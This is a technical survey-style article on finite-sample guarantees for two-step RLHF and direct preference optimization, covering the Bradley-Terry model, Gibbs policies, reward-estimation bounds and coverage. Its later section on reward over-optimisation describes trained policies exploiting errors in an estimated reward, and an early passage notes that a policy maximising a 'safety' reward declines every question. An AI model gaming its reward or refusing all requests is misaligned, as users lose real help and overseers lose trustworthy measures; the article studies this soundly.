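# Statistical guarantees for KL-regularised preference learning with and without a separate reward estimate

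## What do the two methods compute, and what does a guarantee promise?

Preference learning is the stage of training in which a developer adjusts a language model to human judgements about which of two responses is better. It usually follows pre-training on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate responses that people wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), explains that collecting judgements is practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have a single correct answer to imitate.

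Developers use the judgements in two main ways. The two-step method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first estimates a reward function, which gives each response a numerical score. It then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses while staying close to where it started. The direct method fits the model to the judgements without a separate score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For the two-step method, theorists have proved finite-sample guarantees, which bound how far the trained model falls short of the best one after a given number of judgements. It is hard to determine whether the direct method keeps those guarantees, even though both methods start from the same objective and the same model of human choice.

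### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A comparison consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label showing which one a person preferred. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking the latest sources, and the person preferred this second answer. A dataset holds n such comparisons.

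A policy π is the language model, described by the probability π(a|x) that it answers prompt x with response a. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. Most of the theory treats the whole response to a prompt as a single choice, a setting known as a contextual bandit.

Getting from labels to something one can maximise takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Each response has a true reward r*(x,a), and a person prefers a to b with probability

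P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference of 0 into 50%, a difference of 1 into 73% and a difference of 3 into 95%. Labels are noisy under this model, and the noise is useful because it reveals the size of the reward difference. If people prefer a to b 73 times in 100, the two rewards differ by 1. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) puts all rewards between 0 and 1, and so assumes that no response ever beats another more than 73% of the time, which is odd for a pair like the one about South Africa. Other papers allow rewards up to a bound B but need more data, as discussed below.

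The Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit every pattern of preferences. People might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, for instance, and no reward function can reproduce that cycle. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also studies a general preference model, which allows any probability for any pair and includes Bradley-Terry as a special case.

The formula contains only a difference of rewards, so adding any quantity f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Therefore, no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of a reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by such an f(x) have the same optimal policy under the objective below, so finding that policy does not require knowing the absolute level.

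### The two-step method

The first step is maximum likelihood. Write w_i for the preferred response in comparison i and l_i for the other one. The estimate is the reward function r, within some chosen class of functions, that minimises

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ(r(x_i,w_i) − r(x_i,l_i)).

If r is a linear function of fixed features of the text, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on this loss.

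The second step looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x,a)] − β·E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

where the prompts come from a fixed distribution and the responses from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that π produces, of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The KL coefficient β sets the price of separation. (Notation is a trap in this literature. Xiong and colleagues write η for β, while Wu and colleagues write η for 1/β, so two bounds that look alike on the page can depend on the penalty in opposite ways.)

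The KL penalty is useful because the reward estimate is accurate only near the responses in the data, and a policy that moves far from them can score highly without giving good responses. The penalty would still be useful if the estimate measured any one quality perfectly. Without it, the best policy gives a single top-scoring response every time, and Xiong and colleagues note that a policy that maximises a "safety" reward tends to decline every question.

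The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, drop x from the notation, and define

Z = Σ_a π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β) and π*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β)/Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities π*(a) sum to one. Taking logarithms of the second definition and rearranging gives r(a) = β·log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β·log Z. Put this into the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

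The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π*, called the Gibbs policy, is the unique maximiser.

A prompt with three possible responses shows the formula at work. Let β = 0.5.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | exp(r/β) | π_ref · exp(r/β) | Gibbs policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.29 |
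| C | 0.2 | 1 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.53 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing by Z gives the last column. The best response rises from 20% to 53%, and the worst still has 18%. A smaller β moves the policy further. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy gives C about 99% of the probability, while at β = 5 the policy barely moves, to about (0.46, 0.31, 0.23).

Wu and colleagues highlight a property of this formula that proofs often rely on. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio π*(a)/π_ref(a) lies between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). The Gibbs policy therefore gives a response positive probability exactly when the reference policy does. These bounds become weaker as β shrinks, with the upper limit rising from about 7.4 at β = 0.5 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

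Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Developers instead approximate the Gibbs policy with reinforcement learning, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current model, scores them with the estimated reward, and updates the model in small steps.

### The direct method

DPO starts from the same Gibbs formula and reads it backwards. The derivation above already contained the necessary line, here with the prompt restored:

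r*(x,a) = β·log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β·log Z(x).

This expresses the true reward through its own optimal policy. The awkward part is still Z(x), but it depends on the prompt alone and the Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference between two responses to one prompt. Subtract the expression for b from the expression for a, and β·log Z(x) drops out:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(β·log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β·log(π*(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))).

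The probability of a label is now a function of policies only. Replacing the unknown π* by a trainable policy π and taking the negative log-likelihood gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ(β·log(π(w_i|x_i)/π_ref(w_i|x_i)) − β·log(π(l_i|x_i)/π_ref(l_i|x_i))).

The DPO loss is the reward loss from the first step of the other method, with r(x,a) replaced by the policy's implicit reward, β·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). In the worked example, the Gibbs policy has implicit rewards of about −0.51, −0.01 and 0.49. These are the true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 shifted down by β·log Z = 0.51, so the differences between them are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as π_ref gives every response some probability, every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a shift f(x). The change of variables therefore loses nothing if the trainable policy can represent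 any distribution over responses, but no actual network can do this.

The gradient of this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The more strongly the implicit reward favours the rejected response, the more weight the comparison gets.

Direct methods need no reward model and no value network, the additional model that PPO uses to steady its updates. They train by gradient descent on a classification loss over a fixed dataset, without fresh responses from the model or reinforcement learning. However, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, point out that one can always clip or normalise an explicit reward to keep it within a known bound B, while direct methods have no comparable control over the implicit reward.

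Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods share an objective only if the reference policy does not lean too heavily towards the responses that people like less. They begin with a correct observation. Taking the ratio of two Gibbs probabilities gives

log(π*(a|x)/π*(b|x)) = log(π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x)) + (r*(x,a) − r*(x,b))/β,

so a reference policy that leans hard enough towards b leaves the optimal policy leaning towards b too, even though people prefer a. This happens in the three-response example at β = 1, where A stays marginally ahead of B (0.325 against 0.322) despite its lower reward. They conclude that the DPO derivation tacitly assumes this never happens, and that the methods pursue different objectives when it does. That conclusion does not follow from the algebra. The substitution is an identity whichever response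 π* favours. With unlimited comparisons covering every response, and a policy free to take any shape, the DPO loss is smallest at the Gibbs policy in both cases. What their observation does show is that a policy can be exactly optimal under the KL-regularised objective and still favour the response that people like less, and this applies to both methods equally.

### How to read a finite-sample guarantee

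Rafailov and colleagues mention one guarantee for DPO. Because DPO amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model, it has consistency properties under suitable assumptions about the data, meaning that the estimate approaches the truth as the number of comparisons grows without limit. Consistency doesn't bound the error for a finite dataset, but a finite-sample guarantee does. Typically, it guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most ε once n exceeds a stated number, called the sample complexity.

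The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of the dataset. If we collected many independent datasets of size n and trained a policy on each, at most a fraction δ of the policies would have a gap above ε. The gap is an average over prompts, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still do badly on a rare kind of prompt.

The word "gap" covers two different quantities. The regularised gap is J(π*) − J(π), the shortfall in true reward minus the KL penalty. The plain gap is the shortfall in true reward alone. Three policies from the worked example (β = 0.5 again) rank differently on the two measures:

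| Policy | True reward | KL from π_ref | Reward − β·KL | Plain gap | Regularised gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Gibbs policy | 0.675 | 0.323 | 0.514 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Always C | 1.000 | 1.609 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.318 |

A policy that always gives the best response has a larger regularised gap than a policy with no preference training. The table measures the plain gap from the highest reward any policy could reach. Some papers measure it from the Gibbs policy instead, which gives "always C" a gap of −0.325. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) does this, aiming to "compete with the regularized policy" while counting only the unregularised cost.

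By the formula for J above, the regularised gap equals β times the average of KL(π ‖ π*). It can be infinite even when the plain gap is tiny. For example, a policy might match the Gibbs policy except that it puts a probability of one in a million on a response that π_ref never gives. Its expected reward hardly changes, but its KL divergence from π_ref is infinite. Theorists usually rule out such cases by assuming bounded probability ratios.

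A bound on the regularised gap also bounds the plain gap, but at a worse rate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the regularised gap is ε, Pinsker's inequality implies that the learned policy falls short of the Gibbs policy in true reward by at most √(ε/(2β)). With β = 0.5, a regularised gap of 0.01 allows a plain gap of up to 0.1. If the regularised gap shrinks like 1/n, this argument only guarantees that the plain gap shrinks like 1/√n, so two theorems that bound different gaps can't be compared by their rates alone.

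A theorem by Zhao and colleagues is a good one to practise on. Their algorithm collects a first batch of comparisons with responses from π_ref, estimates a reward, and computes the corresponding Gibbs policy. It then collects a second batch with responses from that intermediate policy, and estimates the reward again from both batches. In the notation used here, the batch sizes are of order

first batch: (D²/β²)·e^B·log(N/δ)

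second batch: (1/(βε))·e^B·log(N/δ)

and with probability at least 1 − 6δ the regularised gap of the final policy is at most a constant times ε.

Setting δ = 1/120 gives 95% confidence. Raising the confidence further requires few extra samples, because the sample size depends on δ only logarithmically. It also depends logarithmically on N, which is the size of the reward class or, if the class is infinite, the number of functions needed to approximate all the others closely. D measures coverage and affects only the first batch, whose size grows with 1/ε only logarithmically, through N. Halving ε doubles the second batch.

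The factor e^B weakens the guarantee most, growing from 2.7 at B = 1 to about 22,000 at B = 10. When one response wins almost every time, the logistic curve is nearly flat, so labels give little information about the size of the reward difference. The theorem also requires someone to label responses from a partly trained model, so it does not apply to a fixed, downloaded dataset.

That theorem gives an upper bound on the data this algorithm needs. A lower bound applies to all algorithms. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm has some problem on which it needs at least on the order of log N times the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² comparisons. The first expression is smaller when ε is below β, so the form of the bound depends on the accuracy required. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, for example, the two are 1,000 and 10,000. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized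 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound for problems with many steps in which the learner observes rewards directly. It is proportional to 1/(ε·max{ε, β}), which is the smaller of the same two expressions. The proof gives an explicit constant of about two millionths in front of this expression. Bounds of this kind describe how the need for data grows, but they are of little use for deciding how many labels to buy.

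### What a guarantee takes for granted

All these numbers concern statistical error, the error from having only n comparisons. Optimisation error is separate and arises when training stops short of the policy or reward that the method defines. The theory mostly assumes it away. Xiong and colleagues assume a "policy improvement oracle" that returns the exact Gibbs policy for any reward, and Zhao and colleagues add a second oracle that finds the exact maximum-likelihood reward. PPO is neither kind of oracle, and in a controlled test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues found that it achieved a worse trade-off between reward and KL divergence than DPO even when it had the true reward. No bound on reward estimation can explain that shortfall. Yang and colleagues are more explicit than most, and their analysis of a modified DPO includes separate errors for the limits of the policy class, the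 finite sample and imperfect training.

Two further assumptions recur in nearly every theorem. The first is realisability, which means that the class of functions a method searches contains the true reward (for the two-step method) or the optimal policy (for the direct method). If realisability fails, more comparisons bring the estimate closer to the best member of the class, which may still be wrong.

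Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those that a given policy would produce. When coverage is poor, a reward function can fit every comparison and still be badly wrong about a response that no annotator saw.

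## How accurately can a reward be estimated from a finite set of comparisons?

The first guarantee for the two-step method bounds the error of the regression it begins with. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved the basic version for linear rewards in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and used it to derive bounds for policies. The error bound depends on coverage through a matrix that can be computed from the dataset.

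### The theorem for linear rewards

A linear reward has the form r_θ(x,a) = θᵀφ(x,a), where φ(x,a) is a fixed vector of d numbers describing the prompt x and response a, and θ holds the d weights to be learned. Zhu and colleagues think of φ as a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. Liu and colleagues list typical values of d: 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Fixing φ is a simplification, because in practice the whole network is usually trained.

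Write z_i for the features of the first response in comparison i minus those of the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response wins with probability σ(θ*ᵀz_i), where θ* holds the true weights. The data covariance matrix is

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ.

Now let Δ = θ̂ − θ* be the error in the estimated weights, and measure its size by

‖Δ‖_D² = Δᵀ Σ_D Δ = (1/n) Σ_i (Δᵀz_i)².

The right-hand side is the mean squared error in the estimated reward difference over the pairs in the dataset. If ‖Δ‖_D = 0.1, the estimated reward difference between two compared responses is typically off by about 0.1.

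Suppose θ̂ minimises the loss L from the two-step method over all weight vectors of length at most S, and that θ* is one of them. Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(Δᵀ(Σ_D + λI)Δ) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λS²).

C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. If the data vary in every direction, λ can be zero, and the error is of order √(d/(γ²n)), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The number γ is the slope of the logistic curve at its flattest relevant point:

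γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)),

where R is the largest reward difference that the class allows. (For rewards between 0 and B, R equals B.)

The probability is over the labels alone, with the prompts and responses held fixed. The theorem therefore holds even for badly chosen pairs, but such pairs make Σ_D small in directions that matter.

### The proof

The argument compares how fast the loss rises away from θ* with how far random labels can tilt it.

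*Curvature.* The slope of σ at u is σ′(u) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)), and the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is

∇²L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i σ′(θᵀz_i)·z_i z_iᵀ.

The labels have dropped out. No reward difference exceeds R, so every slope is at least γ, and the loss curves at least as much as γ times Σ_D in every direction. By Taylor's theorem,

L(θ* + Δ) ≥ L(θ*) + ∇L(θ*)ᵀΔ + (γ/2)·‖Δ‖_D².

*Concentration of the gradient.* Let y_i be 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. Then

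∇L(θ*) = −(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − σ(θ*ᵀz_i))·z_i.

Each bracket is a label minus its own probability, so it averages zero and never exceeds 1 in size. There are n of these random errors, but a model with d weights reacts only to combinations of them that lie in a d-dimensional space. Each dimension contributes at most 1/(4n) on average to the squared length of the gradient, measured with the inverse of Σ_D. A standard concentration inequality turns this average into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

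∇L(θ*)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ ∇L(θ*) ≤ C₁·(d + log(1/δ))/n.

*Division.* Since θ̂ minimises the loss, L(θ* + Δ) is at most L(θ*). Putting this into the curvature inequality and applying Cauchy-Schwarz gives

(γ/2)·‖Δ‖_D² ≤ −∇L(θ*)ᵀΔ ≤ √(∇L(θ*)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ ∇L(θ*))·‖Δ‖_D.

Dividing by (γ/2)·‖Δ‖_D leaves

‖Δ‖_D ≤ (2/γ)·√(C₁·(d + log(1/δ))/n),

which is the theorem with λ = 0. A positive λ adds at most 4λS² to the squared error, because θ̂ and θ* both have length at most S. Zhu and colleagues note that the argument tolerates imperfect training. If the final loss is ε above its minimum, the upper bound on (γ/2)·‖Δ‖_D² grows by ε.

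### Where the estimate can still be wrong

The weights affect the labels only through the differences z_i. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). The difference is (0,1), so the comparisons determine only the second weight. This is harmless because the first weight adds the same amount to both rewards. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero to fix the level of the rewards. When each response has its own weight, this sets the average reward to zero. With general features, it need not do so, and other directions may remain unidentified.

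Harm arises when new responses differ in a way that the compared responses did not. For a new pair with feature difference z, Xiong and colleagues use Cauchy-Schwarz to relate its error to the error on the data:

|Δᵀz| ≤ √(zᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ z)·‖Δ‖_D.

The square root is a multiplier that depends on the pair. Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and politeness. In 99 of every 100 comparisons, the responses differ only by one unit of accuracy, and in the remaining one they differ only by one unit of politeness. Then Σ_D has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a new pair that differs by one unit, the multiplier is about 1 if the difference is in accuracy and 10 if it is in politeness, so guaranteeing the same precision for politeness takes about 100 times as many comparisons.

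Without the politeness comparisons, the multiplier is infinite. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting λ to about d/(γ²S²n), which keeps the formula finite, but the bound on the politeness weight is then only a multiple of S, the limit assumed at the start. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, summarise this with a "reward covering number", 1/√(s + λ), where s is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D. This is the largest multiplier for any direction of unit length, about 10 in this example.

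The data can identify the reward difference between two responses that annotators never compared directly. With one prompt and a separate weight for each response, the data identify every reward difference if a chain of comparisons links every pair of responses. For example, if half the comparisons are A against B and half are B against C, the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. Its error bound is √2 times the bound for A and B.

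Zhu and colleagues point out that the multiplier could also be used to choose what to label next, by always picking the pair for which it is largest. Xiong and colleagues quote a lemma that limits how often this method can find a large multiplier, since labelling each pair reduces the uncertainty about similar ones. Their matrix is a sum over comparisons instead of an average, plus λI. With λ = 1 and feature differences of length at most 1, the multiplier computed from that matrix can exceed 1 at most about 3.9d times, or roughly 15,800 times for d = 4,096.

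### The cost of lopsided comparisons

The required number of comparisons is proportional to 1/γ², which grows roughly like e^(2R).

| Largest reward difference R | Win rate at that difference | γ | Comparisons needed, relative to R = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 19 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 875 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 19 million |

Xiong and colleagues report that Meta began the preference training of Llama 2 with 1.5 million open-source comparisons. If we set d = 4,096 and ignore C and δ, the error bound for that many comparisons is about 0.27 at R = 1 and 7.9 at R = 5. The bound at R = 5 is useless, because assuming that all responses are equally good would never be off by more than 5.

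(The literature is careless about R. In the statement of their lemma, Zhu and colleagues print a γ based on the largest single reward, but their proof uses the largest difference, which is twice as big. Xiong and colleagues print the smaller figure too. If the largest difference is 5, this slip makes the required number of comparisons look about 111 times smaller than it is.)

Part of this data requirement is unavoidable. At a reward difference of 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons, and at a difference of 6, about once in 400. No estimator can distinguish the two cases without hundreds of labels.

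Another part comes from the proof, which applies the flattest slope to every comparison, including those between near-equals. The proof also treats all labels as equally noisy, although the variance of a label is σ′ and so falls where the curve flattens. Zhu and colleagues' result for the limit of large n, where the errors become normally distributed, implies a squared error of at most about d/(γn), with one power of γ instead of two. Going from R = 1 to R = 5 then takes 30 times as many comparisons, not 875. The number of comparisons still grows exponentially, but like e^R, which matches the factor e^B in the theorem by Zhao and colleagues.

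In a logistic bandit problem, a learner makes a sequence of choices and sees a yes-or-no outcome after each. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) describes analyses of this problem that keep the slope at each observation instead of replacing it with the minimum. The minimum slope then appears only in an added term and no longer multiplies the leading term, which grows like the square root of the number of rounds. A dataset made up mostly of close contests should therefore give a better estimate than one would expect from γ.

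### Choosing comparisons that stay informative

Choosing which responses annotators see makes it possible to avoid the lopsided comparisons. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factor in earlier online algorithms, which collect new labels during training, to how they choose the second response in each comparison. Several of these algorithms draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, π_ref. Suppose two candidate responses have rewards 10 and 9, and the reference policy's response has reward 0. Both candidates beat it more than 99.98% of the time, so thousands of labels reveal almost nothing about which candidate is better. If annotators compare the two candidates directly, the better one wins 73% of the time.

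Their algorithm, SE-POPO, improves the opponent in stages. It starts with π_ref as the opponent and trains a policy to beat it as often as the best policy would. The trained policy then becomes the opponent for the next stage, and the process repeats about R times. Progress is possible even against a poor opponent: the best response beats it almost always, so a policy that wins nearly as often must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount of reward. Once the opponent is good, win rates convert cheaply into rewards. Let a* be the best response, b the opponent's, and a any response with a reward at most 1 above b's. Then

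r*(a*) − r*(a) ≤ 20R·[P(a* beats b) − P(a beats b)].

The factor is 20R where the general conversion has an exponential. Chen and colleagues conclude that SE-POPO reaches a plain gap of ε with a number of comparisons of order

d·R⁷·log(N/δ)/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where N is again the size of the reward class. This was the first bound for online preference learning under Bradley-Terry to grow polynomially in R. It had been an open problem, and earlier authors had conjectured that the exponential might be unavoidable.

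R^7 is still large. It exceeds e^(2R) at R = 5 (78,125 against about 22,000) but is much smaller at R = 10 (10 million against 485 million). The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, which they are not in the linear-reward model above. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem in an appendix, using a more general measure of complexity. The KL coefficient must shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

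SE-POPO's guarantee applies to the final policy. It does not reduce the error of a reward estimate from a fixed dataset, because SE-POPO does not require estimating how bad the bad responses are. It is also a direct method, since each stage trains the policy on the DPO loss plus one extra term.

Chen and colleagues tested the diagnosis by running an iterative form of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, once with both responses from the current policy and once with one from the starting model. After the second round, the win rates against the starting model were 87.0% and 86.8%, respectively. The average rewards differed more, at −3.35 and −4.09. This is expected if win rates against a weak opponent level off while rewards can still improve, but the evidence is from a single small comparison.

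*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead measures performance by preference regret, the accumulated shortfall in win probability. This avoids the exponential factor, but the factor can return when the shortfall in win probability is converted into a shortfall in reward.

### Reward classes that are not linear

A similar theorem holds for any finite class of N reward functions that contains the true one. Let r̂ be the member that maximises the likelihood, and let P̂ and P* be the estimated and true probabilities that the first response wins. A lemma that Chen and colleagues take from earlier work implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

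E[(P̂ − P*)²] ≤ 4·log(N/δ)/n,

where the average is over new pairs from the same source as the data.

The reasoning is simpler than in the linear case. Each comparison tends to lower the likelihood of a wrong reward function relative to the true one. The chance that a function with mean squared error s still has a higher likelihood than the true one after n comparisons falls exponentially in n·s. Summing this chance over N functions gives the log N term in the error bound.

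This bound contains no γ, because predicting who wins is no harder when the winner is obvious. The factor returns when one converts probabilities into rewards. The slope of the logistic curve is at least γ, so an error in probability corresponds to an error at most 1/γ times as large in the reward difference, and

E[(error in reward difference)²] ≤ 4·log(N/δ)/(γ²n).

This is the linear theorem with log N in place of d. The two results agree closely where both apply. For example, a grid with 100 possible values for each of d weights has log N ≈ 4.6d.

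Wu and colleagues give a sharper constant for rewards between 0 and 1. In their online setting with T rounds, the squared errors in reward difference over all pairs collected so far sum to at most 2e·log(NT/δ). The constant 2e is about 5.4, close to 1/γ at R = 1 (5.1) and far from 1/γ² (25.9). This again suggests that one of the two powers of γ is an artefact of the simpler proof.

The bound is too weak to use for a full neural network. A reward model with 7 billion 16-bit weights belongs to a class whose log N can reach 78 billion, which is more than the number of comparisons people could label. Trained reward models generalise from far fewer comparisons, and counting the functions in the class doesn't explain why.

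Zhu and colleagues instead bounded the error in the weights of a smooth nonlinear reward. Their bound contains a term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as a function of its weights, and this term does not shrink as n grows. They leave removing it as an open problem.

General reward classes also need a replacement for the multiplier √(zᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ z). Wu and colleagues use an uncertainty measure based on how much two reward functions can differ on a new pair when they nearly match on the data. This measure reduces to the matrix formula for a linear class, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network.

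### What the theorem assumes about labels

The gradient step of the proof requires the label errors to be independent and to average zero. The errors are not independent if the dataset contains near-copies of the same comparison. Including every comparison ten times instead of once adds no information, but it multiplies n by ten and shrinks the bound by a factor of √10.

The common practice of splitting rankings into pairs breaks independence in a milder way. For InstructGPT, an early chat model from OpenAI, annotators ranked K responses to a prompt, and the developers split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs. Four responses give six pairs, all from one person's judgement on one occasion. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate from split rankings still satisfies a bound of the same form, provided the rankings follow the natural extension of Bradley-Terry to K responses. In that bound, n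 is the number of rankings, not pairs.

Data collected online needs a different version of the assumption, because earlier labels influence which pairs are compared later. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) assumes that, given the prompt and the two responses, each label is independent of everything that came before and follows the Bradley-Terry probability. Proofs under this condition typically need a bound that holds at every round simultaneously, which adds a logarithm such as the log T in the result by Wu and colleagues.

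The Bradley-Terry model is the more doubtful assumption. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the model. But Liu and colleagues stress that human feedback varies between annotators, and a mixed population can violate Bradley-Terry even if each person's preferences follow it.

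Suppose half the annotators assign rewards of 4, 2 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. Across the population, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Under Bradley-Terry, these rates imply that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true rate is 74%, so no single reward function fits all three. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, maximum likelihood estimates A's reward to be about 1.60 higher than C's. If they compare only A with C, the estimated difference is about 1.05. More labels make each estimate more precise but don't close the gap between them.

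## When does an estimated reward lead to a good policy?

The bounds on reward error hold on average over pairs like those annotators compared. A trained policy gives different responses, because training moves it towards responses with high estimated reward. The policy's quality therefore depends on how accurate the estimate is for the responses it tends to give. With a fixed dataset, annotators cannot label those responses to correct the estimate.

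### Splitting the gap into three parts

Let r̂ be the estimated reward and π̂ its Gibbs policy, proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/β). Choose any policy π as a comparator, for example the best policy π*, and let Ĵ be the regularised objective with r̂ in place of r*. Then

J(π) − J(π̂) = [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

In the first and last brackets, the KL penalties cancel and leave only reward errors. The middle bracket follows from the earlier formula J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). With r̂ as the reward, π̂ takes the place of π*, so the bracket equals −β·KL(π ‖ π̂). This gives the decomposition that Xiong and colleagues use:

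J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − β·E[KL(π ‖ π̂)].

The first term measures how much r̂ underestimates the reward of the comparator's responses, and the second measures how much r̂ overestimates the reward of the learned policy's responses. The third term is never positive, so it can only reduce the gap. The identity holds for any r̂, but it assumes that training reaches the Gibbs policy exactly.

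In the earlier three-response example, A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and β = 0.5. Suppose the estimated reward is correct for B and C but off by 1 for A, and the comparator is the true Gibbs policy.

| Estimated reward of A | Error under comparator | Error under learned policy | KL term | Regularised gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (too high) | −0.179 | 0.617 | −0.202 | 0.236 |
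| −1 (too low) | 0.179 | −0.029 | −0.095 | 0.055 |

Overrating A does about four times as much harm as underrating it by the same amount. The learned policy gives A 62% of the time when A is overrated but only 3% of the time when it is underrated, so underrating A hardly matters.

### The learned policy seeks out errors

The comparator in the first term does not depend on the data, so the term averages the reward error over a fixed distribution, and positive and negative errors partly cancel. We cannot rely on the same cancellation in the second term because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, the reward error and the policy that weights it depend on the same dataset, and the policy puts the most weight where the estimate is highest.

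Selecting responses for their high estimated reward does harm even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose 100 responses have the same true reward, and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. The highest estimate will exceed the true reward by about 0.75 on average. Now add a response whose reward is 0.7 above the others and known exactly. A policy that always picks the response with the highest estimate will pick one of the worse responses about 63% of the time.

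In language models this produces reward over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the estimated reward strictly lowers the true reward. The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The experiments in that paper used a "gold-standard" reward model to label comparisons in place of people, which made the true reward measurable throughout training. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted curve for the gain in gold reward as

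d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. By this formula, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. The same paper found that a curve of this form also fits directly trained policies, with win rates in place of gold reward.

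Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted classifier does badly on new examples from the same source as its training data, whereas an over-optimised policy changes the source by giving responses whose quality the data does not show. They ask whether the dataset lacks the information needed to avoid over-optimisation, or whether the usual methods fail to use information it contains.

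### Measuring coverage

Suppose that both responses in every comparison come from π_ref. Huang and colleagues measure how well such data cover a policy π by the coefficient

C^π = E_π[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)].

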